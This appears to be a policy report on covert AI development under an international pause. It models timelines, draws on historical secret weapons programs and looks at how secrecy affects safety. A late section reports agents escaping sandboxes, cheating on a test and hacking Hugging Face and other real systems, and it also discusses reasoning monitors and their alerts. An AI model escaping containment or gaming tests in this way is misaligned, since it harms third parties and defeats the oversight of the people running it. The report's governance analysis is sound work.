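ln(400 × 12.3) ÷ ln(3) = 7.7 years

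The hidden program therefore needs more than two years to match one further year of open work, but the total is still well short of 14 years. It would take 14 years only if the program's algorithms improved as slowly as about 1.8-fold a year.

A rate that low is plausible if the agreement works as planned, because it is meant to slow algorithmic research everywhere. A member of the AI Futures Project suggested an even lower rate for a long shutdown, in which a covert project with 100,000 chips might make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient in ten years. That is 1.3-fold to 1.6-fold a year. The long delay in AI 2040 depends at least as much on slow algorithmic progress as on a shortage of chips.

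Critics doubt that governments could slow algorithmic progress that much. One imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that makes its model subtly smarter. By the time an understaffed American regulator responds months later, European and American companies have copied the method. He doesn't think regulation could slow progress more than twofold. If the hidden program's algorithms improved at exactly that halved rate, 1.7-fold a year, it would need more than 15 years to get one year past the starting frontier. If it also made an equal amount of progress on its own, with no overlap, its algorithms would again improve threefold a year and the wait would return to 7.7 years.

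The critic who asked about the dates also objected to the starting point. China would be unlikely to accept a pause that left its models a year behind America's, and would probably insist on catching up to the permitted level first. A covert project could then start with a frontier model. Training a better one from scratch would still take enormous computation, but the project could improve the existing model with further training and use copies of it as researchers from the first day. The formula does not account for either advantage.

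Other objections suggest the covert project would be weaker. One commenter believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a program without replacements would run out of working chips before its 5.5 years ended. Another expects high-quality training data to become scarcer than computing power by 2028 to 2030. The AI Futures Project considered including data in its model and decided it probably wasn't worth it, but left the question open in its reply. A data shortage would hurt a hidden program more than open developers if the program couldn't buy data without revealing itself.

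### Which input moves the answer most

The next table varies one input at a time from the base case, in which R is 200, e is 0.5, g is 3 and the delay is 5.5 years.

| Input | Range | Years to match the starting frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersal efficiency | 0.9 to 0.3 | 4.9 to 5.9 |
| Chips lost each year | none to 17% | 5.5 to 6.6 |
| Share of visible research chips in the largest run | a tenth to all | 3.4 to 5.5 |
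| Hidden chips | 3 million to 200,000 | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Share of the open algorithmic pace the program keeps | all to half | 5.5 to 10.9 |
| Yearly algorithmic gain, 95% interval of the 2024 study | 6.3 to 1.8 | 3.2 to 10.3 |

The wait depends most on the algorithmic inputs, because chips and efficiency enter the formula only through a logarithm. A fifteenfold difference in the number of hidden chips changes the wait by two and a half years, and the full uncertainty about the efficiency of training across fifty sites changes it by one year. Ho and colleagues give a wider range for algorithmic progress, from no gain to 50-fold a year. At 50-fold a year the wait would be a year and a half, and with no gain it would never end.

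If the program's yearly algorithmic gain is threefold (g = 3), finding half of its hidden chips would delay it by less than eight months. Lowering that gain to twofold would delay it by 3.2 years. To achieve the same delay by seizing chips, inspectors would have to find 97 percent of them.

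## How fast past covert weapons programs were

In the running case, the hidden program needs 5.5 years to match the starting frontier if its algorithms improve as fast as open ones, and 10.9 years if they improve half as fast. The slower pace is an assumption, since nobody has observed a covert AI program. Secret nuclear and biological weapons programs are the closest available evidence of how much secrecy slows research.

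### Setting up a fair comparison

A program's length depends on when the count starts. The US Army took over the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945, three years later. Counting from the government's first uranium committee, in October 1939, gives almost six years.

Hymans (2013), in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, times each nuclear weapons project from when a country's top leaders clearly commit to building a bomb to the first test or the first usable weapon. By that definition, states had started seventeen projects by 2013. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded, and those three took about seventeen years on average. If the starting date had no effect on success, there would be only about a 0.6 percent chance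 that all seven early projects would be among the ten successes, so the decline was probably not luck.

The programs also had to hide from different people. The Manhattan Project hid from Germany, Japan and the American public, but it faced no international inspectors or satellites. Iraq and Libya had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections. Pakistan and South Africa had not joined when they built their weapons, so they could lawfully keep inspectors out of their most sensitive plants.

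In the table below, Iraq's spending comes from Hymans. The figures for biological programs come from a 2014 book by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons and interviewed people who had worked on them. The amounts are in the prices of different decades.

| Program | Period | Reported spending | Hidden mainly from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1945 | about $2 billion | wartime enemies, the public | bomb in three years |
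| South Africa, nuclear | 1974–1979 | not compared | foreign intelligence, suppliers | first bomb in about five years |
| Pakistan, nuclear | 1972 to the mid- or late 1980s | not compared | foreign intelligence, suppliers | usable weapon in 12 to 15 years or so |
| Iraq, nuclear | 1981–1991 | about $1 billion | inspectors, intelligence, suppliers | no bomb |
| Libya, nuclear | 1970s–2003 | not compared | inspectors, intelligence, suppliers | no bomb |
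| Soviet Union, biological | 1972 to about 1992 | about $35 billion over sixty years | other treaty members, much of its own staff | large stocks of known agents, few new ones |
| South Africa, biological | twelve years | over $30 million | other treaty members | poisons for assassinations |

Staff numbers are harder to compare. The Manhattan Project employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak, most of them builders and plant workers. The Soviet biological program employed thousands of people at hundreds of facilities, while Iraq's had about a hundred people. The running case, with 1,200 to 2,000 people, is small compared with the two superpowers' programs.

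### Secrecy without scarcity

The Manhattan Project worked in secret but had almost everything it needed. It spent $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's money, which is about twice the cost of the chips in the running case. When copper for its electromagnets ran short, it borrowed thousands of tonnes of silver from the US Treasury.

The Manhattan Project could also use wasteful methods. Natural uranium contains too little of the lighter isotope that can sustain a nuclear explosion, so a bomb maker has to enrich it by raising that isotope's share. The project's scientists considered gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the heavier gas from the lighter, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, dropped them because they kept breaking down. According to the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012), the project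 turned instead to gaseous diffusion, a more certain but very expensive method. Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp as writing that early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. A program that has to hide its power use can't rely on methods that need so much electricity.

Secrecy still slowed the work. Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required. At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, the physicist Richard Feynman worked with a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant. By his account, they finished three problems in nine months. Then Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission for Feynman to tell them what the work was for, and they finished nine problems in three months,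 nine times the earlier rate. Feynman recalled that they began inventing better procedures themselves.

This is one man's recollection of one small group, and the new procedures might have come with practice anyway, so it can't be applied to the whole project. But it suggests that people who don't understand their task can't improve it. That matters in AI research, where much of the progress comes from engineers noticing something odd in a training run.

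Oppenheimer also held regular meetings where cleared scientists discussed the whole design. In 1944 the laboratory discovered that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simple bomb it had planned, and within weeks it had reorganised around a much harder design. Scientists who already knew about one another's work could presumably switch tasks faster. But the meetings also meant that a spy could learn more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949.

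### Delays that came from hiding

Iraq started its secret nuclear program after Israel bombed a half-built Iraqi reactor in 1981. It put most of its effort into electromagnetic separation, a slow method that the United States had used in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned as inefficient. Iraq chose it partly because it was easier to hide. The method was described in open publications, and the parts attracted less attention than centrifuge parts would have.

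Iraq also tried centrifuges, but had to buy through foreign firms willing to help. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes an order for about fifty rotors, the spinning part of the machine, which Iraq could not yet make from the extremely strong steel it wanted. The company H+H agreed to supply them in late 1988 or early 1989 but couldn't meet the specifications, and the centrifuge program was delayed. Other equipment travelled by truck through Turkey and arrived only at the end of 1989, about eight months before Iraq invaded Kuwait. An open buyer could have gone to a more capable supplier, if any had been willing to sell.

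The covert penalty is the delay a hidden program suffers compared with the same state working openly. Estimating it from past weapons programs is complicated because a state that openly announced a bomb program in the 1980s would have lost its suppliers and perhaps its reactors. Some of Iraq's delay came from other countries' refusal to sell, which Iraq would have faced even if it had hidden nothing. A state that openly broke an AI agreement would also lose access to chips.

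A program that moves its work for security reasons can lose skills as well as time. The Japanese terrorist group Aum Shinrikyo lost know-how when it moved its biological weapons work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji over security worries, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ouagrham-Gormley's book. The American and Soviet biological programs also had long delays and repeated failures when they moved development or production between sites. The running case is closer to those moves than to Aum's, because its fifty sites have to reproduce one another's results.

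Secrecy can also protect a bad idea from criticism. In the late 1940s Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put the physicist Ronald Richter in charge of a secretive laboratory on an island in the Andes to achieve controlled nuclear fusion. Hymans reports that Richter had no peer-reviewed publications. After four years Richter claimed success and Perón announced it to the world, but Richter had misread his experiment. Outside physicists could have found the error early, but by then Perón had lost the support of most of them. A hidden AI team could similarly mistake a flaw in its tests for a breakthrough, although it could at least compare its models with published ones.

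None of these cases provides a figure for the total time lost to hiding. The delays overlap, and some would have happened anyway.

### Programs that succeeded in secret

South Africa built its first bomb in about five years, counting from 1974, while few outsiders knew what it was doing. It had started building its enrichment plant a few years earlier, so the whole effort took somewhat longer. The country had its own uranium and an established nuclear industry, and it used an enrichment method its own engineers had developed. It eventually built six bombs and dismantled them before admitting in 1993 that they had existed.

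The same government's biological program ran for twelve years and produced little beyond poisons for killing individuals. Both programs were secret, so secrecy alone can't explain why one succeeded and the other did poorly. Their goals, staff and funding also differed.

Pakistan depended much more on foreign technology. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs in the mid-1970s while working for the European enrichment company URENCO. Within a few years Pakistan had bought enough equipment with civilian and military uses to set up a secret plant at Kahuta. The National Security Archive describes the American and allied effort to stop it as half-hearted, because the Cold War made other goals more important. Pakistan therefore worked under less pressure than its secrecy suggests. If other governments need a state as an ally, they might respond just as weakly to its secret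 AI program, even after discovering it.

### The Soviet biological program

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its program. It still denied the program existed after a fatal anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979. No other covert weapons program on record had comparable resources.

The program's results were mixed. Eden and colleagues repeat a report that it made hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria and scores of tons of smallpox virus and plague bacteria. In its last two decades, however, the program mainly aimed to engineer new agents, and Ouagrham-Gormley concludes that this work never got beyond an exploratory stage.

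She attributes this to both secrecy and the Soviet system. To limit what any one person knew, the authorities avoided direct links between parts of the program, and teams then had great trouble turning laboratory samples into larger batches. Rigid plans, shortages and political interference encouraged staff to follow the official procedure even when it didn't work, and sometimes to fake results. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, which studies a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough without skills staff had built up over years.

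The United States ended its biological weapons program in 1969, before the convention existed, so it never had to hide the program from other treaty members. The program cost about $700 million over 27 years but produced only a small arsenal, which Ouagrham-Gormley blames on poor coordination, repeated reorganisations and low priority. It had much less to hide than the Soviet program, yet achieved less, at least in quantity. This suggests that secrecy doesn't explain everything that went wrong in the Soviet program.

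The Soviet program could produce known agents in bulk under heavy secrecy, but it struggled to make new ones. If secrecy hurts discovery more than production, it would slow a covert AI program less in reproducing published methods than in trying to go past the permitted frontier. However, the Soviet record is weak evidence that secrecy hurts discovery more, because new agents are harder to make than known ones even without secrecy.

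### Management, know-how and small teams

Scholars disagree about why so many recent programs have done badly. Hymans blames management. He argues that the early nuclear powers let their scientists make technical decisions, as even the Soviet Union did for its bomb, while many later programs belonged to states where a ruler could overrule experts at will. Iraq's scientists lost their initial enthusiasm after years of distrust and interference. Libya bought a bomb design and a complete kit for a large centrifuge plant from Khan's network, but much of the equipment was still in its packing crates when inspectors came to collect it after Libya gave up its program.

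National wealth doesn't explain the pattern. In Hymans's comparison, average income per person at the start of each project, in 1990 dollars, was $3,773 in the states that built a bomb and $5,520 in those that failed.

He also rejects treaty inspections as the main cause of the slowdown, because they were weak until the early 1990s and the slowdown had started in the 1970s. Inspectors therefore probably didn't stop many programs directly, but hiding could still have been a heavy burden, because how much leaders sacrifice for secrecy depends on what they fear. Iraq had good reason to fear another attack even if inspectors would have found nothing.

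The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer also stresses weak states, but distinguishes Iraq from Libya. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam Hussein divided Iraq's government into competing pieces, while Muammar Gaddafi dismantled much of Libya's. In both countries, leaders found it hard to check what their scientists were doing. VCDNP, a research center in Vienna, reports that she also argues neither leader made the bomb his top priority.

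She and Hymans disagree about how close Iraq came. According to *Unclear Physics*, the Wilson Center's announcement of her seminar, Iraq "almost managed it", while Libya "did not come close". Hymans notes that after nearly ten years Iraq had only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections, estimated that the earliest Iraq could have had a bomb from its own material was 1994. Hymans thinks even that date was too early. If the IAEA was right, Iraq would have needed at least 13 years, still less than the average for the three later projects that succeeded.

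Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* gives secrecy a larger role. She argues that a weapons program depends on tacit knowledge, the skills people learn by working together and can't fully write down. She cites a bird flu experiment that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, and was published as an eight-page article. Tacit knowledge spreads when people meet, move between teams and admit mistakes. Secrecy restricts all of this, so a covert program has trouble using even the expertise it already has.

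In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp argues that nearly any state can now build basic centrifuges without foreign help, and that others would find it very hard to detect them. He found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). He estimates that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build, for perhaps $20 million, a plant that makes enough material for one bomb a year.

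In his best-documented example, the US government asked the Union Carbide Nuclear Company around 1960 to find out how easily other countries could build centrifuges. A team of no more than 15 people learned to make every component and ran a set of linked machines within 15 months. The team started from a design that an Austrian engineer had brought from the Soviet Union, and it did not have to hide from its own government or build a bomb.

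An earlier Union Carbide study estimated that a small secret plant would take about five years for an industrial country such as Sweden, six and a half for an intermediate one such as Brazil, and eight for a country with little industry, which would also need foreign help. So even the people most worried about centrifuges expected a secret weapons program to take several times as long as the 15-month demonstration. Much of the extra time comes from the larger task rather than secrecy.

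*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* disputes Kemp's view of the cases that worry governments most. It argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea bought parts illegally because they couldn't make centrifuges themselves. Both views could be right, since a country may buy parts because it can't make them or because buying is quicker, and several of Kemp's successful countries never tried to build a bomb.

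Kemp also agrees with part of Hymans's case. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says states still need to know how to run a research program, and that not knowing how probably held back Libya and possibly Iraq. They disagree mainly about how common this problem will be, with Kemp expecting it in only a small subset of future programs and Hymans expecting it in most.

### Separating secrecy from other causes

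No two programs differ only in how much they hid, so the effect of secrecy cannot be tested directly. But two Chinese projects of the same period were roughly equally secret, and politics made a very large difference to their progress. China tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting the program and three years ahead of schedule. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who protected his scientists from political interference. China's nuclear submarine project was still unfinished when the Cultural Revolution began in 1966 and the government sent many experts to work on farms.

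Comparing countries by treaty membership suggests the opposite. Pakistan and South Africa succeeded without having promised inspectors access, whereas Iraq and Libya failed after promising it. Four countries are too few to settle this, and they differed in industry, expertise and leadership. But the pattern is what we would expect if hiding from inspectors is harder than hiding from spies alone.

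The seventeen-year average covers only the projects that finished. War ended Iraq's program after about ten years, so nobody knows whether or when it would have succeeded. Counting it as a failure assumes it was incapable of finishing.

The historical record leaves out programs that nobody discovered. Slow programs are more likely to appear in it because outsiders have more time to find them. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of finding a program each year, they find 23 percent of five-year programs before completion and 58 percent of seventeen-year ones. This bias matters less for nuclear bombs than for biological weapons, because most states that build nuclear bombs eventually test or reveal them, while a state may never reveal its biological weapons.

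Iran's centrifuge program ran for more than 15 years before outsiders exposed it in 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. The Wilson Center reports that such programs may have gone unnoticed for so long because, until the mid-1990s, most Western experts thought centrifuges were too complex for the countries pursuing them. People assessing covert AI programs could repeat that mistake if they conclude that training across fifty sites is too difficult and stop looking for it.

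Despite these problems, the nuclear record gives a rough upper estimate of the slowdown. If secrecy caused the entire increase from seven years to seventeen, a hidden program would work at 41 percent of the open pace, and the running case would take 13.2 years instead of 5.5. Secrecy almost certainly didn't cause all of the increase, and a state with strong AI companies would probably manage its program better than Iraq did. But the seven early projects were also secret, so the comparison leaves out any delay that secrecy caused in them. The assumed half pace is plausible, though the historical evidence is too weak to favor it over, say, two thirds.

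### Software and fissile material

A state that steals or downloads an AI model can copy it perfectly and run it the same day, whereas a state that steals a bomb design still has to produce the highly enriched uranium gram by gram. Libya's unopened crates of centrifuge equipment therefore have no close equivalent for a finished model, but they do for the next model, which the program still has to train itself.

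The physical demands also differ. The 1960 Union Carbide study put the power needs of a small centrifuge plant at about 4 MW, compared with hundreds of megawatts or more for gaseous diffusion. The running case needs around 500 MW in total, which is comparable to a diffusion plant, and each of its fifty sites draws more than twice as much power as the centrifuge plant. But a training run can be split across fifty small sites, which would be hard to do with a diffusion plant.

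Centrifuges also show the risk of relying on large, visible equipment to detect a covert program. The switch from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges cut the power a bomb program needed by a factor of at least fifty, so inspectors could no longer count on finding a huge plant. If AI algorithms became three times more efficient each year, the computation needed for the same result would fall by a factor of fifty in less than four years.

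An AI team may have less trouble than biological weapons programs did. Living organisms change and respond to small differences in handling, so a procedure that worked in one laboratory can fail in another. Software is more repeatable because a team can rerun the same code. The two fields are most alike in the difficulty of scaling up. Biological teams struggled to go from a flask to a factory, and AI teams often find that a method that worked in a small model fails in a large one.

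AI could also weaken the barrier that Ouagrham-Gormley describes. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, argue that language models may supply some of the practical knowledge for which weapons programs once needed experienced staff. They also cite a more sceptical view, that states with weak institutions may struggle to use AI as they did with earlier technology. Both effects could apply to a covert AI program, where an AI agent can explain an unfamiliar error to an isolated engineer, but a frightened manager may still hide a failed training run.

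Allison and Herzog use a distinction between three strategies that fits AI well. A state can hide its weapons program, sprint openly for a bomb, or hedge, which means building up lawful skills and equipment while putting off the decision. A hedging state needs hardly any secrecy. A state hedging on nuclear weapons still has to produce enough material for a bomb after it decides to build one, which gives others some warning. A state that hedged on AI with 500,000 lawful H100e at one site could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. It would need no smugglers, closed towns or disguised buildings, and other governments would have less than two months to respond.

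## How secrecy affects accidents and safety practice

A slow program can still be dangerous if it makes more mistakes at each level of capability. As with speed, a covert program should be compared with an open one run by the same state, because a government that neglects safety in its secret laboratories may neglect it in public ones too. Past accidents suggest that secrecy usually makes an accident worse once it has started, but its effect on how often accidents start is less certain.

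### How secrecy could cause harm

Outside experts can't review a design they don't know about, and workers may not know what they are handling. Managers may suppress reports of near misses for fear of being blamed or exposing the program. When one site finds a fault, rules against sharing information between sites can stop the warning from reaching the others. After an accident, leaders may delay or avoid calling a hospital or a foreign specialist because the call could reveal the program.

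Secrecy may also encourage haste. If outsiders have a 5 percent chance of finding the program each year, an extra year of safety tests adds about that much risk of discovery. But open developers also hurry because they have competitors, while a hidden program that has passed a frozen frontier may know of no competitors and so have less reason to rush.

The Manhattan Project risked an accident because the people handling its uranium didn't understand the danger. Feynman recalled that the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, saw workers moving uranium dissolved in water, and learned that they planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. Water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction can start with far less enriched uranium than a bomb needs. The Army thought the plant was safe because it would never hold enough enriched uranium for a bomb, but didn't know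 about the effect of water. Most of the staff couldn't spot the mistake because the Army hadn't told them what the uranium was for. Oppenheimer said Los Alamos couldn't take responsibility for the plant's safety unless someone explained the physics to the staff, and he sent Feynman to do it.

### Three Soviet accidents

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The tank's cooling had failed, so the water evaporated and the dry salts blew up. The blast reportedly killed nobody immediately, but fallout settled along a strip about 300 kilometres long. The authorities evacuated about a thousand people from the nearest villages within two weeks and nearly 10,000 more over the next two years. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary too widely to be useful.

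Poor design explains the explosion, since staff could not easily reach the tank to repair it and its instruments did not give adequate warning. Secrecy caused harm afterwards, when many villagers kept eating contaminated food for months without knowing why it was dangerous. The Soviet government also did not acknowledge the accident until 1989, so waste engineers elsewhere could not learn from it.

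An authoritarian government made this easier, but democracies also hid releases from their weapons plants. In December 1949 the American plutonium plant at Hanford deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment, and people living nearby found out only in 1986. Britain was less secretive when a plutonium reactor at Windscale caught fire less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion. The government banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland within days, although it withheld the full inquiry report for thirty years. Windscale's existence was already public, so the government could ban milk without revealing a secret plant.

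The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk came from a program that was hidden in this stronger sense, because a treaty had banned it. In early April 1979 a military laboratory released spores into the air over the city. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson reported in *Science* in 1994 that it had identified 77 patients, of whom 66 died. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

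The fullest account of the cause is second-hand and comes from Ken Alibek, who later helped run the Soviet program. He wrote that workers had removed a clogged exhaust filter, that a supervisor failed to record this in the logbook, and that the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Mistakes like this also happen without secrecy. In 2019 an ordinary vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant to treat its exhaust gas and infected more than 10,000 people with brucellosis, a disease that people usually catch from livestock.

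Secrecy probably increased the death toll in Sverdlovsk after the anthrax leak. Local doctors did not know about the leak, and about a week passed before an autopsy revealed anthrax. Some victims fell ill as late as six weeks after the release, and early antibiotics could have protected many of them. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. Admitting the leak would have meant admitting a treaty violation, and the leaders of a covert AI program would face the same choice after an accident.

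Chernobyl is a weaker example, although people often blame it on Soviet secrecy. The power station was not secret. One of its reactors exploded on 26 April 1986, partly because of a fault in the control rods, which operators push into the core to stop the reaction. The rods had graphite tips, so under some conditions pushing them in briefly increased the power. Soviet specialists had measured this effect in 1983 while starting up a reactor of the same type at Ignalina in Lithuania.

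According to a 1992 report by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisers, the designers told the other plants about the effect and promised changes, but most of the changes didn't follow. The designers apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. Despite the warning, the operators at Chernobyl didn't know that the emergency shutdown button could make the reactor explode. Bad design and a weak regulator explain at least as much of this as secrecy does. Secrecy mattered more in an earlier accident, a partial meltdown at Leningrad in 1975, whose lessons never properly reached the operators of similar reactors.

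Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within months. Thousands of people who were children at the time later developed thyroid cancer, many of them after drinking contaminated milk. The authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearest town and announced the accident only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout.

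### Evidence against a simple link

Open industries also fail to pass on warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. An engineer at the company that built the reactor warned that the same mistake could uncover the core at another plant. The warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island, who made that mistake in March 1979, and half the core melted. A presidential commission published the story of the missed warning within seven months, and the industry set up an institute to share such lessons. After Chernobyl, by contrast, Soviet officials blamed the operators for years.

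The best evidence that a secretive program can be safe comes from the US Navy, whose reactor designs are classified. The Navy says it has operated for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the program for more than thirty years, interviewed officers himself and placed inspectors in the shipyards who reported to his headquarters rather than to the shipyard managers. Examiners still test the crews regularly.

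This record is impressive but proves less than it seems. Civilian power reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and the cores of five large ones have melted, a rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy would have expected 1.75 accidents and still had a 17 percent chance of none. Naval reactors are also smaller, and most of the data on their safety comes from the Navy itself.

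The Soviet navy kept similar secrets and had a far worse safety record. A coolant leak on the submarine K-19 killed eight men within weeks in 1961, and a refuelling accident at Chazhma Bay killed ten in 1985. Since both navies were secretive, the difference must come mostly from design, training and inspection. But the American program never had to hide its existence. Congress funded it, and civilian reactor experts with security clearances reviewed its designs. A covert program could copy Rickover's inspectors more easily than those outside checks.

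A hidden program also has a motive for caution that an open one lacks, since an accident may expose it. The Sverdlovsk outbreak, for example, led the United States to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention. But fear of exposure mainly discourages accidents that outsiders can see. It does little to make managers fix problems that stay inside the building, and once something has escaped, it gives them a reason to deny the accident.

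### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems escaped their sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that was trying to cheat on its test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and these made up 93 percent of the problems that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside a software storage service.

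Staff had seen signs of this for weeks. One team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI rebuilt the storage service and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. As at Chernobyl, knowledge of a fault didn't reach everyone who needed it. OpenAI wasn't hiding from foreign inspectors, so such secrecy can't explain the failure.

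Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company described more than 17,000 recorded events and said it didn't know which model was behind them. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

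The leaders of a covert program could have read Hugging Face's notice too, and might have recognised their own model in it, but they could not have called the company to ask without revealing the program. Hugging Face would then have kept looking for a human attacker, and the leaders would have had to work out from their own records what their agents had done.

### What outsiders added

Axios reported that in the weeks after late July, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during testing, so the incident no longer looked like one company's failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another kind of failure, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice government form found the real one on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Each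 report gave other developers something specific to look for in their own records. A hidden program could use these reports but would not add to them, so if it were the first to have a new kind of failure, nobody else would be warned.

OpenAI also brought in outside investigators, announcing on 29 July that the security company CrowdStrike was checking its account of the incident and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Their 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). So it leaves out the warnings of May and June.

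METR has since said that a full investigation requires investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government could give its own cleared investigators this access, perhaps more readily than a company would give it to METR. But those investigators would answer to the state that ordered the program and could not publish a finding that the state wanted to ignore.

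Courts and journalists got information that OpenAI and Google had not volunteered. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The article also notes that no court has tested the allegations and that a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

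So even the open program in this comparison can be slow and incomplete in disclosing accidents. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached a government health statistics site, and wrote to a general public inbox. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a security company's review of 59 public incidents, in which companies took a median of 70 days to disclose and fully explained the root cause in only 24 percent of cases.

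GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to California officials, the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The paper recommends that governments require reports of near misses and of failures during training and internal use. If they do, developers that work openly should become safer, and hidden programs will be less safe by comparison, except where they can learn from the published reports.

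### Safety tools a hidden program could copy

Much of what OpenAI learned is now public, and a covert program could use it without talking to anyone. The most useful tool may be a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent plans something forbidden. OpenAI had such monitors but hadn't applied them to these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but that estimate may be too optimistic because OpenAI improved the system knowing about this incident. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses for ordinary ChatGPT customers can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

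Monitoring takes computing power, but the delay is small. If the program in the running case spent a tenth of its computing power on monitoring, the formula for matching a fixed frontier gives an extra wait of

ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln(3) = 0.096 years

or about five weeks on top of 5.5 years. A program that skips monitoring to save time gains very little.

Stronger isolation also helps a covert program stay hidden. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a storage service that had its own connection for downloading software. A covert program could copy the software it needs once and then cut the connection. Its fifty sites would still need links to one another, so an agent that escaped at one site might spread to the rest. If its agents found a flaw in commercial software, the program could patch its own copy, but reporting the flaw to the maker, as OpenAI did, might raise questions about who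 had found it.

A hidden program could also investigate a break-in itself by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face did this with GLM-5.2 when commercial models refused to process its records of the attack on its systems because their safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker.

Tools help only if someone acts on their alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Yet California alleges that when another agent escaped during training on 20 September, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours. In a covert program, the night shift at one of fifty sites may not know what the machines are for. Like the workers at Oak Ridge, they would then have trouble recognising the danger, and they might have no authority to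 stop a run that the program's leaders consider vital.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes remedies for a project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but would need approval from someone more senior to prolong the halt. Staff could dispute a decision anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute. Before each new stage, the developers would have to convince a board of technical experts that it was safe to continue.

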